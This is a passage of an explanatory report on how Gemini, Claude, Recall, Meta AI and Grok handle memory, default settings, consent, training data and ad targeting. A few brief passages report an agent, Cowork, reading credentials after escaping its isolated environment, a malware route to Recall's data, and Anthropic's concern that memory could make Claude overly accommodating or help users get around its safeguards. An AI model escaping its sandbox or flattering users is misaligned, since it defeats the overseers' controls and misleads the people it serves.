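Some of these errors come from the sources themselves. People write chats partly to tell an assistant what they want, whereas the emails in an inbox weren't written with an assistant in mind. Woodward gives the example of a parent who doesn't love golf but has hundreds of photos from a golf course because they love their son, who plays. More photos from the same course would only make the wrong conclusion look better supported. The white paper gives no rates for any of these errors, so readers can't tell from it how common they are.

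### What the user agrees to

Users choose whether to turn on Personal Intelligence and which apps to connect. People who had already connected apps to Gemini kept those connections, but only for basic features such as looking up information. If they began to set up Personal Intelligence, Google turned off the old connections and had them choose again. OpenAI had not asked users to choose again when it extended ChatGPT's memory in April 2025.

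Some of the choices cover several apps at once. Google's current help page, *About personalization with Connected Apps*, lists Google Workspace as a single item that includes Gmail, Calendar, Drive, Docs, Chat, Meet and other apps. Search services are another item, which includes Maps, Shopping, Flights and Hotels. Google has added contacts and Google Wallet to the list since January. Wallet can include payment methods and information from linked financial accounts. Once a user connects an app, Gemini also gets access to whatever they add to it later.

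According to the help page, Google uses the connected data to create "personal insights" about users, their relationships and the people around them. Depending on the settings, it can infer from photos where a user has been and how they are related to others in the pictures, partly by linking the user's face to places and times. Woodward wrote in January that Gemini is meant to avoid making unprompted assumptions about sensitive matters such as health. The help page warns that the connected data may include information about race, religion and health. The data also covers friends and relatives who appear in the photos or wrote some of the emails, and who have no say in whether the user connects it.

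Google's account of training has become less reassuring as it has added detail. Woodward wrote that Gemini does not train directly on a user's inbox or photo library. Google trains on "limited info", such as prompts and Gemini's responses, after taking steps to filter out or obscure personal data. In his example, Gemini uses the picture of the license plate to answer, but Google does not train on it. The white paper from the same month adds that Google also trains on the summaries, excerpts and inferences that Gemini uses to produce an answer. According to the help page, when an email or file is short or especially relevant, "the summary may just be the email or file".

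So Google can truthfully say that it doesn't train on a user's inbox and still train on the full text of an email from it, but only if the email is relevant to something the user asked and the user has left on the setting that lets Google train on Gemini activity. Someone who read only the January announcement would not know this.

### Who got Personal Intelligence, and what Google added

Google first offered the feature to adults in the United States who paid for its AI Pro or AI Ultra plans, then to free US users in March 2026. According to Android Authority's *Gemini's most personal feature is making its biggest expansion yet*, Google opened it in April to paying users in the rest of the world, except the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. This included subscribers to the cheaper AI Plus plan. Google promised free users outside the United States access within weeks.

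| Feature | First release | Default | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saved info | 19 November 2024, paying users, English only | Gemini saves what the user asks it to save | 13 March 2025: more users, over 40 languages |
| Recall of past chats | 12 or 13 February 2025, paying users, English only | Gemini searches when the user asks | August 2025: no need to ask, under personal context |
| Search history experiment | 13 March 2025, most countries | Opt-in | January 2026: Search becomes one of the apps in Personal Intelligence |
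| Personal context, later "memories" | 13 August 2025, select countries | On | 26 February 2026: free users outside Europe; spring 2026: United Kingdom |
| Personal Intelligence | 14 January 2026, paying users in the United States | Opt-in | 17 March 2026: free users in the United States; April 2026: paying users elsewhere, except most of Europe |

Google then used the same connected data in more features. On 19 May it began releasing Daily Brief to adult subscribers in the United States. Gemini compiles this morning overview from connected apps and chats, so it now goes through users' email without waiting for a question. In June, Google extended personalization to the pictures Gemini makes (Washenko, 2026, *Google expands personalized intelligence to Gemini app image creation*). In October it brought Personal Intelligence to Android Auto, its software for cars, where a driver can ask for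 directions to a doctor's appointment without knowing the address.

Business Today's *Google Gemini in Android Auto can now use your Gmail and Photos* reports that the car version still excluded the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the United Kingdom and Nigeria. Britain therefore had chat memory, which is on by default, but not this feature, which users must turn on. Punto Informatico's *Personal Intelligence di Gemini arriva nel mondo, Europa esclusa*, an Italian report on the April release, attributes the exclusion to European privacy law. That may be right, but it would mean that the law, or Google's reading of it, is a bigger obstacle to using email with permission than to using chats without asking.

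### Opposite defaults, and the objections to each

Critics of the August 2025 release objected that Google had turned memory on without asking users first. PPC Land argued that the default put the burden on users to discover the feature and find the switch. Engadget's *Gemini will remember more (or less) of what you say* advised readers to change the setting as soon as it arrived if they didn't want memory. TechRadar's *Gemini is about to remember everything, unless you tell it not to* was calmer and described turning memory off as "a slight effort".

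Some of the criticism was mistaken. PPC Land contrasted Google with OpenAI, which it thought required users to turn memory on. In fact, outside Europe, OpenAI had enrolled everyone who had left its older memory feature on. PPC Land also quoted a widely shared X post warning that personal context would let Gemini train on people's chats by default. Personal context affects what Gemini tells the same user later, and a different setting governs training, but Google had announced changes to both in one blog post, which made them easy to confuse. The main objection still holds. People who never opened the settings had a memory they had not chosen. Google's reason, that answers would be more relevant, is a reason to offer the feature, but it doesn't explain why Google couldn't have asked users first.

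Google made Personal Intelligence opt-in, citing privacy and control, so the objections concern what happens after a user turns it on. Fortune pointed out that anyone who broke into a connected account could reach information from several services. Punto Informatico noted that the feature, once on, applies to every prompt unless the user switches it off in a menu. Google told Fortune that Gemini would use personal data only when it judged this helpful. If both are correct, Gemini decides for each prompt whether to use the data.

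The most serious objection came in October 2026, when Google changed what it could do with connected data. *Google makes a privacy policy exception to use your Gmail and Photos* (Sood, 2026) reports that Google still does not use Gmail, Drive or Photos content to personalize ads by default, but the updated policy makes an exception for people who connect that content to Google services that show personalized ads. Sood observes that a user may be happy for Google to use their hotel booking to suggest a restaurant, but not to choose ads.

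Sattelberg (2026) writes in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that disabling Personal Intelligence is not enough to opt out. Sood describes separate controls for Google's search services, where users can disconnect Workspace and Photos or turn off personalized recommendations. Even then, information Google has already saved in the history of those services may remain. The opt-in requirement protected people who never connected anything, but it left Google free to change the feature's purpose for those who did.

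Google's two stated reasons don't explain why the defaults differ. Email would make answers more relevant too, and users might like control over their chats as much as over their photos. On 23 November 2026, a date given in ETV Bharat's *Google AI Mode Can Now Use Drive And Wallet* (2026), Google announced more connections for AI Mode, the part of Search that answers in conversation. AI Mode will use a person's Gemini chats only if they opt in. Google also said that Search would begin tailoring answers to users' recent searches, which they could turn off. These choices don't fit the guess that Google treats chats as less sensitive than email and photos, or the guess that it thinks people who write to Gemini expect Gemini to remember.

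In all these cases, the default can be predicted from whether the data moves from one Google product to another. Gemini uses Gemini chats, and Search uses searches, unless the user objects. Each needs permission to use the other's data or email. Google has not stated any such rule. Under it, a user's conversation about their health would be available to Gemini's memory by default but not to AI Mode until they agree, although Google holds the conversation in both cases.

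## Claude: from search on request to memory on by default

Claude got memory later than ChatGPT and Gemini. In February 2025, Gemini subscribers became able to ask about their old chats, and in April ChatGPT began drawing on past chats automatically, but Claude couldn't look back at earlier conversations until August. Anthropic then went through three designs in eleven months. It gave automatic memory to workplaces before individuals, the reverse of OpenAI's order. At first, users had to turn it on.

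### Search on request, August 2025

On 11 August 2025, Anthropic first let some users ask Claude to search their past chats (*Release notes*, 2026). The feature was available on Max, an individual plan that costs more than Pro, and on the workplace plans Team and Enterprise. According to the help page *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude finds the relevant passages by retrieval-augmented generation. The search appears in the chat as a separate step, and Claude links to the old conversations it used. A search from an ordinary chat covers every chat outside projects, while a search inside a project covers only that project.

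Anthropic spokesperson Ryan Donegan told the technology site BGR that the search feature was not persistent memory. He said Claude would search only when told to and would not build a profile of the user (*Claude AI Can Now Search And Reference Past Conversations*). That was true of the search feature, but a month later Anthropic released another feature that wrote a summary of the user.

BGR's instructions for searching past chats began with turning the feature on in settings. A year later, according to Anthropic's help page, search was on by default once an account had access to it. Search is still a paid feature, so free users now have memory but can't ask Claude to find an old chat.

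### A daily summary, for workplaces first

On 11 September 2025 Anthropic released memory to Team customers. Its announcement, *Bringing memory to teams*, also included Enterprise customers, but the release notes date their access to 18 September. Once users turned memory on in the settings, Claude could write a first summary from their existing chats. It updated the summary every 24 hours and used it as context for each new chat outside a project.

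The design was close to ChatGPT's existing background process. The main difference was that Claude's users could read and edit the summary. ChatGPT had no comparable summary page until June 2026. If users told Claude in a chat to remember or forget something, the change took effect in the next conversation, without waiting for the daily update. Willison, who had complained about ChatGPT's version, was glad that users could see and edit Claude's, though his subscription didn't include it and he hadn't tried it.

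Each project had a separate memory. If a consultant kept one project per client, what Claude remembered about one client would stay out of its work for another. OpenAI had introduced a similar separation as an option a few weeks earlier, but Anthropic applied it to every project and called it a "safety guardrail".

Anthropic said it had designed memory to be useful at work and to avoid sensitive conversations. In this version, the summary focused on the user's role, projects, working style and technical preferences, so it might have left out a personal detail such as a vegetarian diet, even if the user had mentioned it while planning a dinner party.

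Incognito chats, which don't add to memory or appear in the user's chat history, arrived on the same day. Free and Pro users got them too, although they didn't have memory yet. On workplace plans, employers can still see incognito chats because account owners can export them, and Anthropic keeps the chats for at least 30 days.

### What Anthropic tested before individuals got memory

Anthropic had promised in September to keep testing memory before offering it more widely. Six weeks later, on 23 October, it opened memory to Max subscribers, with Pro subscribers to follow over the next two weeks. Subscribers had to turn memory on themselves in the settings, according to Anthropic's instructions, and MacRumors' *Anthropic Brings Automatic Memory to Claude Pro and Max Users* (2025) called it an opt-in feature.

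Anthropic said it had first run "extensive safety testing" on sensitive topics related to wellbeing, and it named three risks. Memory might reinforce harmful patterns in a user's conversations, for instance by carrying a user's conviction that their colleagues are plotting against them into each new chat. It might also make Claude too accommodating, if Claude keeps adjusting to what a user has liked before. And it might help people get around Claude's safeguards, perhaps by making a false claim about their job in one chat and relying on it in the next.

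Anthropic wrote that the tests showed some of Claude's responses "needed refinement" and that it had made "targeted adjustments" to how memory works. Its announcement doesn't describe the test conversations, give their number or any failure rate, or identify the adjustments, so nobody outside the company can judge from it whether the adjustments were enough. Axios' *Anthropic's Claude adds new memory features* reported that the company had tested memory "to confirm" that it wouldn't cause such harms, which suggests a cleaner result than Anthropic described. Anthropic deserves some credit for naming ways memory could do harm even when it works as intended, since OpenAI's published scores mostly measure whether memory works.

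Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's chief product officer, told Axios that the company was working toward Claude "understanding your complete work context and adapting automatically".

Free users got memory on 2 March 2026, a little over four months after Max subscribers. Anthropic was trying to hold on to a surge of new users at the time, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Anthropic's release notes don't mention a later release of memory in any country, so Europe doesn't appear to have been a separate stage, unlike with ChatGPT and Gemini. According to the notes, some connections to outside data, such as health records from a phone, are available only in the United States.

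### From a daily summary to entries written during the chat

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the daily summary with a set of categorized entries that Claude reads and updates during conversations. If a user mentions that a project deadline has moved to September, Claude can save the new date during the chat and have it from the start of the next conversation. Under the old design, the summary could keep the old date for up to a day unless the user asked Claude to correct it.

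Five weeks earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite change. It stopped having ChatGPT write notes during a chat and switched to dreaming, a later step that combines remarks from several chats. Claude's entries have an advantage over those notes because Claude can update an entry when the facts change, which should help with stale information. Noticing what to save is harder, since Claude has to do it while answering a question, and Anthropic describes no later step like dreaming. Anthropic announced its new design without scores like OpenAI's, so there is no good way to tell which approach gives an assistant the better memory.

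The redesign also changed what happens when a user deletes a conversation. With the daily summary, Claude removed the conversation's contents from memory within 24 hours. Syracuse University's *Claude has a memory, here's how to use it* therefore told users they could delete a chat about catering for a meeting if they didn't want Claude to keep suggesting sandwich platters. This no longer works, because the memory entries remain after the chat is deleted and the user has to delete them separately.

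This makes an objection in The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* more serious. The article pointed out that Claude used to wait until a conversation ended before summarizing it, which gave users a moment to decide that it wasn't worth keeping. They can still change their minds, but now they need to know that there are two things to delete.

Anthropic moved users to the new system gradually and expected that some memories might be lost. Until 9 September, users could export their old memory and paste it back in, marking whatever Claude seemed to have forgotten. A few Team and Enterprise organizations still had the daily summary in late November.

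### One memory for chat and Cowork

Cowork is Anthropic's agent for longer tasks, such as preparing a report, a spreadsheet or a presentation. It started in January 2026 as a preview for Max subscribers with a Mac. In July Anthropic began letting it run in the cloud, so work could continue after the user closed their laptop. On 25 August Anthropic gave Cowork the same memory as chat, as announced in *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*.

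In one of its examples, a conference organizer works out the agenda with Claude in a chat and later asks Cowork for a budget. Cowork already has the headcount, the city and the speakers. Information from a Cowork task can also shape an answer in a later chat. Cowork uses this memory only when it runs in the cloud, and the change did not include Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

Users can read, edit or delete the entries, which are listed as short files under "Topics" in the settings. If Claude has a company's old name, for example, editing one file corrects the name in every later conversation. According to Engadget's *Claude's memory now works across both chats and Cowork sessions*, users could already view and edit memories by topic for some weeks before the August announcement.

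The Next Web worried about combining months of personal context with a system that can act. It cited researchers who found in July that Cowork could read passwords and other credentials on a Mac after escaping its isolated environment. That incident is a weak example because Cowork was running on the user's own computer, where it doesn't use the shared memory. The general worry is more reasonable, because a wrong memory in a chat may lead to a poor answer that the user can ignore, but Cowork might put the same error into a budget that the user sends to colleagues.

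Three days after the release, TechRepublic's *Claude Memory Now Follows You Into Cowork* (2026) noted that users couldn't keep memory on in chat and off in Cowork. By 22 November, Anthropic had partly addressed this with a switch that turns memory off for a single chat or Cowork task, according to its updated help page. The user must set it before sending the first message and can't change it afterwards. Unlike an incognito chat, a chat with memory off stays in the user's history, and Claude can still find it in later searches. Someone who never wants Cowork to use their memory would have to turn it off for every task.

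Anthropic also weakened the separation between projects and other chats. At the end of August, its help page still described each project's memory as separate from other projects and from chats outside them. By late November, Claude used a project's memory together with the user's general memory, and chats outside the project could use what Claude had learned in it. Memory still didn't pass directly from one project to another. Users who want the old separation can turn off "Use account memory" on the project's page.

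The consultant with two clients should therefore check that setting. She may have created her projects when Anthropic described their separation as a safety feature, and the help page lists no exception for older projects. Anthropic's release notes have no entry for this change.

### Sensitive topics

The August release added a setting for sensitive topics, which is off by default. While it is off, Claude does not save information about a user's health, race, ethnicity, religious beliefs, politics, gender identity or "other similar areas". The first time Claude declines to save something for this reason, it shows a notice where the user can turn the setting on. Once the setting is on, Claude saves information about these topics from then on but doesn't go back through earlier chats. If the user later turns the setting off, Claude deletes the sensitive entries it has saved.

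Anthropic's example of why someone might want this setting on is a gluten allergy. Claude can then take the allergy into account when it suggests recipes for the week, without the user having to mention it each time. Vegetarianism is a less clear case. People avoid meat for their health, for religious reasons, or because they don't like it, and Anthropic hasn't explained whether Claude treats a diet as sensitive when the user gives no reason.

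Claude does not save certain information to memory even if the user asks, including government identification numbers, financial account numbers, criminal history, immigration status and anything that violates Anthropic's usage policy. Claude tells the user when it can't save something for these reasons. In November Anthropic applied a similar rule to whole conversations. If Claude has used a person's linked bank or investment accounts in a chat, it is designed not to save anything from that chat or search it later.

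When the sensitive-topics setting is on, Claude shows a notice every time it saves something in one of these categories. David Gewirtz of ZDNET objected, The Next Web reported, that people who are struggling and want help might not be reassured by a warning whenever they discuss the problem. That is a real drawback, but without the notice, users would have to keep checking the list of files to find out what Claude had saved about their health.

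The setting depends on Claude recognizing sensitive remarks, and Anthropic published no error rate with the announcement. It also applies only to memory, so a subscriber can keep a diagnosis out of the topic files and Claude can still find the conversation about it in a search. The subscriber can prevent this by also turning off search or by deleting the chat, or could have avoided it by using an incognito chat.

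### How the default moved

In October 2025, individual subscribers had to turn memory on themselves. By 25 August 2026 it was on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, but the release notes don't record when this changed. MacRumors' *Anthropic Adds Free Memory Feature and Import Tool to Lure ChatGPT Users* (2026) described free users enabling memory in the settings in March, which suggests it was still opt-in then. The default may have changed with the July redesign, but that is a guess.

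In its August announcement, Anthropic didn't explain why it had changed the default or what happened to subscribers who had seen the offer in October and left memory off. OpenAI had addressed the second question for ChatGPT users when it expanded memory in April 2025.

| Date | Free | Pro and Max | Members of Team and Enterprise organizations |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | No memory | No memory | Off until the member turns it on |
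| 23 October 2025 | No memory | Off until the user turns it on | Off until the member turns it on |
| 2 March 2026 | Available, apparently opt-in | No change announced | No change announced |
| 25 August 2026 | On | On | Off until an owner allows it and the member turns it on |
| 31 October 2026 | On | On | On in most new organizations; in older ones, off until the member turns it on |

Workplace accounts have two memory settings, one for the organization and one for each member. In August, Anthropic's help page described both as off by default, so an owner had to allow memory before any employee could turn it on. The Next Web saw the contrast with consumer accounts as deliberate, since it left the decision to a company's compliance team.

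That contrast lasted about two months. In most organizations created on or after 31 October, memory is on by default for each member, unless that person had already turned it off with the same account. Anthropic exempts organizations that handle health records under the American privacy law HIPAA, government platforms and its teachers' program. Each member must still choose whether memory includes sensitive topics.

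Anthropic also changed what happens when an owner turns memory off. In August, this immediately deleted every member's memories. By November, it only stopped Claude from using and adding to them, and Claude could use them again if the owner turned memory back on. The change prevents a company from deleting everyone's memories by accident, but employees can't view or delete their own entries in the settings while memory is off, which is when they might most want to remove them.

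In its August release notes, Anthropic originally listed memory as on by default for Free, Pro and Max plans and off for Team and Enterprise organizations. That sentence was still there on 4 September, but by November Anthropic had removed it without adding an entry about the new default for organizations. An employee whose company signed up in November starts with memory on, and would have to check the help page or their own settings to find out.

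## Microsoft, Meta and xAI: memory under other defaults

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eventually turned chat memory on by default for most individual users, but they asked permission before an assistant could read someone's email. Microsoft and Meta made different choices. In May 2024 Microsoft planned to sell computers that would record what was on the screen unless the user turned this off. In 2025 Meta decided to choose people's ads partly from their conversations with its assistant, and in most countries the only way to refuse was to stop using the assistant. xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, stayed closer to the approach of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

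### What Recall stored

Microsoft announced Recall on 20 May 2024 as a feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers with a chip for running AI on the device. The first were due on 18 June. TweakTown's *Microsoft announces Windows 11 24H2 is still coming despite Recall controversy* describes Recall as a default option in the original plan.

Recall took a picture of the screen every few seconds, and software on the PC recognized the text in it. Recall saved the pictures in a folder and the text in a database. The user could scroll back through a timeline or search for something they had seen. Someone who remembered a chickpea recipe but not the website could describe the recipe and get a picture of the page.

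Recall saved pictures of whatever appeared on the screen, including other people's messages and documents the user had opened only once, whereas ChatGPT's saved notes came from what people had typed to ChatGPT. Recall skipped copy-protected content and private browsing windows in supported browsers. Users could also exclude apps and websites, pause the recording or delete pictures, and an icon showed when Recall was saving new ones.

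In *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* (2024), Microsoft defended Recall as useful and private. Some of its testers found Recall much easier than searching their browser history, and others used it to review an online course or find a presentation. Microsoft said the pictures stayed on the PC and that it would not receive them, share them with other companies or use them to train the AI on Copilot+ PCs.

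This was a good answer to concerns about Microsoft looking at the pictures, but the critics worried more about other people getting into the PC.

### What the critics found

Two days after the announcement, a critic quoted in CRN's *Microsoft Makes Security, Privacy Changes To Recall Feature For Copilot+ PCs* warned that Recall would make a chief executive's laptop a more attractive target for hackers. He also thought it could make it easier for an oppressive government to reach a journalist's sources, and for another user of the same device to impersonate its owner.

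The security researcher Alexander Hagenah then showed how little skill an attacker would need. He released TotalRecall, a tool that extracted information from Recall's database, and said there was "no rocket science" in it, according to HotHardware's *Microsoft Flips Off AI Recall After Alarming Privacy Backlash Concerns*. The database used a format that many programs can read. ITPro's *Third time lucky?* reports that Recall left passwords, financial information and private keys in unsecured text files and took pictures of credit card and social security numbers.

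Sources disagree about whether this material was encrypted. Microsoft wrote in June that Recall encrypted the pictures, while iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability* calls the original database unencrypted. Both could be right if the encryption covered the whole drive. Drive encryption protects a stolen laptop that is switched off, but once the owner signs in, any program running under the owner's account, including a malicious one, can read the files. Microsoft's list of changes included encrypting the search database, which supports the critics.

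The critics found these problems before the launch because Microsoft had already put Recall in a test version of Windows. Recall stored its data on the PC, which kept it away from Microsoft but also let researchers open the files on a computer they controlled and see how badly Recall protected them. Outsiders can't inspect in the same way the memories that OpenAI and Google keep on their servers.

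### From on by default to opt-in

On 7 June, eighteen days after the announcement, Microsoft said Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Recall would also require Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system that can recognize a face or fingerprint, and would decrypt its screenshots only after the user confirmed their identity. Microsoft said it had heard "a clear signal" from customers that it could make the choice easier and improve the safeguards. It didn't mention Hagenah's tool or say that anything was wrong with the first design.

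Six days later, Microsoft removed Recall from the June launch. Microsoft said members of the Windows Insider Program, who test early versions of Windows, would get it first "in the coming weeks", but they waited much longer.

In September Microsoft described a rebuilt version of Recall in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024). The new design centred on an enclave, a protected area of the PC's memory that other programs can't read directly. Engadget reported that users would also be able to remove Recall entirely, and that Recall would limit rapid repeated attempts to access its data.

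Engadget's *Microsoft is rolling out its controversial Recall feature to Windows Insiders* reports that Microsoft postponed the test again in October, to "refine the experience". The blogger Vivian Voss dates the first Insider preview of the new version to November 2024. The preview ran only on computers with Qualcomm chips at first, with AMD and Intel models to follow, according to Thurrott's *Recall and Click to Do Launch in Preview for Dev Channel Testers*. Microsoft made Recall generally available in April 2025, ten months later than first planned.

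| | Plan of May 2024 | Release of April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | On | Off until the user turns it on |
| Opening the timeline | No separate identity check | The user confirms their identity with Windows Hello |
| Search database | Other programs on the user's account could read it | Encrypted, with the enclave protecting the data |
| Passwords and card numbers | Recall could capture them | A filter is meant to keep them out |
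| Getting rid of it | The user could turn off the recording and delete pictures | The user can also remove the whole feature |

On work computers, an administrator can prevent Recall from saving pictures but can't turn it on for an employee.

Recall is the clearest case of outside criticism getting a company to reverse a default. Google kept its August 2025 default despite criticism. Microsoft's critics had some advantages. They could demonstrate the harm on a real computer, whereas Google's critics objected mainly to the lack of consent. Microsoft also hadn't released Recall yet, so it could change the default without taking a feature away from anyone. People also seem likely to mind a record of their whole screen more than a record of their chats with one program.

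Microsoft added memory to its chat assistant, Copilot, in April 2025, the same month it released Recall. This separate feature keeps details about users across conversations, so it is much more like ChatGPT's memory than like Recall's searchable record of the screen.

### Recall in 2026

The argument over Recall's security continued after the rebuild. In March 2026 Hagenah reported to Microsoft that a program running under the user's own account could still collect Recall's contents once the user had unlocked them. He considered the encryption sound and the enclave "rock solid", but found a weakness in the software that displays the timeline, which runs outside the enclave.

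Microsoft closed the case on 3 April, saying the behaviour was within Recall's documented design and was not a vulnerability. Its position has some merit, because malware running under a user's account can often read that user's files anyway. But Recall could also give the malware a searchable record of what the user had looked at before the computer was infected. Microsoft had also said that its design restricts malware that tries to "ride along" when the user unlocks Recall, and Hagenah's demonstration looks very much like that kind of attack.

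By then Microsoft may already have lost confidence in Recall for other reasons. In January, Windows Central's *You won* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft considered Recall a failure in its current form and was looking for ways to develop the idea, possibly under another name. Microsoft hadn't confirmed this, and the article doesn't explain how the company was judging failure. Low use may have been one reason, since an opt-in feature with a bad reputation and special hardware requirements has few potential users at the start.

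In October, TechRadar's *Windows 11 could get a very different take on Recall* described Context Vault, an unreleased feature that Microsoft was testing. Users add material to it by hand, and it takes no automatic screenshots. If Microsoft releases it in that form, the company will have moved from recording almost everything by default to saving only what the user chooses.

In August 2026, OpenAI nevertheless released Computer History, which is closer to the original idea, though it was opt-in from the start and takes no screenshots.

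### What Meta AI knew about its users

Meta AI is the assistant in Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp. At the end of 2024, Meta gradually began letting it remember details from one-to-one chats on WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) gives the example of a user who asks for breakfast ideas, is offered an omelette and replies that they are vegan. Meta AI can remember this and use it in later recipe suggestions. As with ChatGPT's first memory feature, users could ask it to remember something or let it pick up details on its own. They could delete memories at any time, and Meta AI didn't save memories from group chats.

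In January 2025 Meta announced that Meta AI would also use data from Meta's social networks. In the company's example, a user asks for a weekend family activity. Meta AI suggests tickets for a country music show at the local arena and a table for brunch, based on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, the videos of country singers they recently watched, and a saved memory that they have a partner and two small children.

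Meta told TechCrunch that people could not opt out of the new personalization, according to Maginative's *Meta AI Rolls Out New Memory and Personalization Features*. For example, a user could delete a memory about their children, but could not stop the assistant from using the country music videos they had watched. Google was more cautious two months later, when it made its Search history experiment opt-in.

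Meta released both features in the United States and Canada first. It divided the release by country and app and, unlike OpenAI and Google, didn't announce early access for paying subscribers.

### Using conversations to choose ads

On 1 October 2025 Meta announced that from 16 December it would also use people's conversations with Meta AI, by text or voice, to choose the posts, videos and ads they saw on its apps. A person who chatted about hiking might see hiking groups, friends' posts about trails and ads for boots. Meta (2025) said that more than a billion people used the assistant each month, including those who used it inside the company's other apps.

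Meta began notifying users on 7 October, ten weeks before it was due to start using AI chats to personalize content and ads. MacRumors (2025) reported that Meta wouldn't use conversations from before 16 December. ChatGPT's April 2025 upgrade had included old conversations, but users could turn it off. Reuters' *Meta to use AI chats to personalize content and ads from December* (2025) reported that Meta's users would have no opt-out, and Meta confirmed this to Hersey and Figueiredo for *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads* (2025).

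Meta headed its list of settings "You're in Control". The settings were real, but none of them answered the main objection.

| What a user might want | Could they have it? |
|---|---|
| Delete something Meta AI remembers | Yes |
| See fewer ads on a particular topic | Yes, in the ad settings |
| Keep WhatsApp chats with Meta AI from affecting Facebook and Instagram | Yes, by not linking the WhatsApp account to the others |
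| Use Meta AI without their chats affecting ads and recommendations | No |

The United Kingdom, the European Union and South Korea were exempt, at least initially. OpenAI had also left out Europe and South Korea when it first gave ChatGPT subscribers memory in April 2024. Most people elsewhere could refuse only if they stopped using Meta AI.

Meta also said it would not use conversations about religion, sexual orientation, politics, health, ethnic origin, philosophical beliefs or trade union membership to show people ads. It made no such promise about the posts and videos it recommends. As with Claude's sensitive topics, it is unclear whether a remark about diet would count as health.

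Meta mainly argued that using AI chats this way was not very new. It already used likes, follows and viewing habits to choose what people saw, and it called the use of AI chats a "natural progression". Christy Harris, a privacy and data-policy manager at Meta, told reporters that people already assumed their chats influenced ads and that Meta wanted to be transparent before it started using them.

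The linguist Emily Bender rejected this in an interview for *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business* (Roytburg, 2025). She said people have an "illusion of privacy" with chatbots and tell them things they would never post. She also expected the change to give Meta a financial reason to keep people talking, and feared the chatbot might start nudging them into revealing information useful to advertisers.

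Bender offered no evidence that Meta AI was doing this, and she presented it as a concern about what might come next. Her point about incentives is stronger. Meta told Roytburg that ads wouldn't appear inside the conversations, but longer conversations can still help it sell ads elsewhere. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had said in May that the assistant would eventually make money through ads or subscriptions. Harris's argument isn't a full defense of Meta either, because people may have expected the company to use their chats this way without agreeing to it.

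Bender was especially worried about young people. Meta replied that teenagers' Instagram accounts have the strictest limits on sensitive content, including in interactions with its AI. These limits restrict what Instagram recommends to teenagers but don't let them stop their chats from influencing the recommendations.

Meta AI may collect information about people who avoid using it. Naidu (2025), in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*, found that Facebook's revised privacy policy also covers what other people tell the AI about a user. If a man asks Meta AI for gift ideas for his sister, who has just had a baby, Facebook may record information about her. This doesn't establish that Meta would use that information to choose her ads.

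The same policy change covered what people share with Meta AI about others on Instagram, according to Naidu (2025) in *Instagram begins use of AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*. Instagram could also use information from across Meta's services to personalize Meta AI.

Unlike Google, which usually asked before moving data between its products, Meta moved data from its social networks to its assistant, and then from its assistant to its ads, without an opt-out in either case. The main exception was WhatsApp, where users decided whether to link their accounts. Even after Google's policy change of October 2026, its users could limit how Gmail and Photos data influenced ads, and ChatGPT users could do the same for their memories. Meta's users could see and delete what the assistant remembered, but they had no similar control over how Meta used their conversations.

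### Grok's memory

xAI announced memory for Grok in April 2025, a week after OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past conversations. It was more than a year behind ChatGPT's first memory test, though several months ahead of Claude. eWeek gives the example of a user who mentions a fitness routine and later gets a workout plan that fits it.

The feature began as a beta on Grok's website and phone apps, and xAI planned to add it soon to the version of Grok inside X. Users could delete individual memories in the chat or turn the whole feature off in the privacy settings, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*. The off switch suggests, but doesn't prove, that memory was on by default.

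xAI promoted this control as the feature's main advantage. "Memories are transparent," it wrote, and users could see "exactly what Grok knows" and choose what it should forget. The comparison with ChatGPT was partly fair, since ChatGPT listed its saved notes but not what it had gathered from past chats. Grok's late arrival may have helped here, since xAI could see which parts of its rivals' designs people disliked.

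MacRumors' *Grok AI Chatbot Gains Memory Feature for Smarter, Personalized Chats* (2025) noted that telling Grok to forget a chat did not delete the chat from the user's history. Users who wanted to remove both the memory and the chat had to delete each separately, as Claude users did after the redesign of July 2026.

Grok's memory launch also excluded the European Union and the United Kingdom. Six days earlier, Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2025) had opened an inquiry into the use of Europeans' public posts on X to train Grok. The timing is weak evidence of a connection, because the inquiry was about training rather than memory and the Irish regulator has no authority over the United Kingdom.

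## Agents that work between conversations: ChatGPT's dots and Claude Duet

In most of the releases so far, memory changed how an assistant responded to a user's request. In September 2025 OpenAI introduced Pulse, which did research overnight based on a ChatGPT user's memory and connected apps, without being asked. Google's Daily Brief did something similar from May 2026.

Pulse and Daily Brief only give people something to read, so a badly chosen topic wastes little more than a minute of their time. In autumn 2026 OpenAI released agents called dots, and Anthropic released one called Claude Duet. These also look for work without being asked, but they can then do it, such as preparing an invoice, building a web app or, with permission, writing to a customer.

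### Scheduled tasks came first

Anthropic had built many of Duet's parts before it announced the product. According to Anthropic's release notes, Claude could repeat tasks in the Chrome browser on a schedule from November 2025, and Cowork could repeat longer tasks on a schedule from February 2026. Since July, scheduled Cowork tasks have run even when none of the user's devices is online. OpenAI took a similar step for workplaces. Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* describes agents that run in the cloud and that a team can build and share.

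With a scheduled task, the user decides what the agent does and when. A baker who has Claude list her unpaid invoices every Friday gets that list, but it won't include the email a hotel sent on Tuesday to cancel its standing order. A dot or Duet is supposed to notice the cancellation too, and judge whether to interrupt her about it. Memory matters more for this than for the Friday list, because the hotel may not say in its email that it buys a third of her bread, so the agent has to know that already or look it up.

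### Who could have a dot

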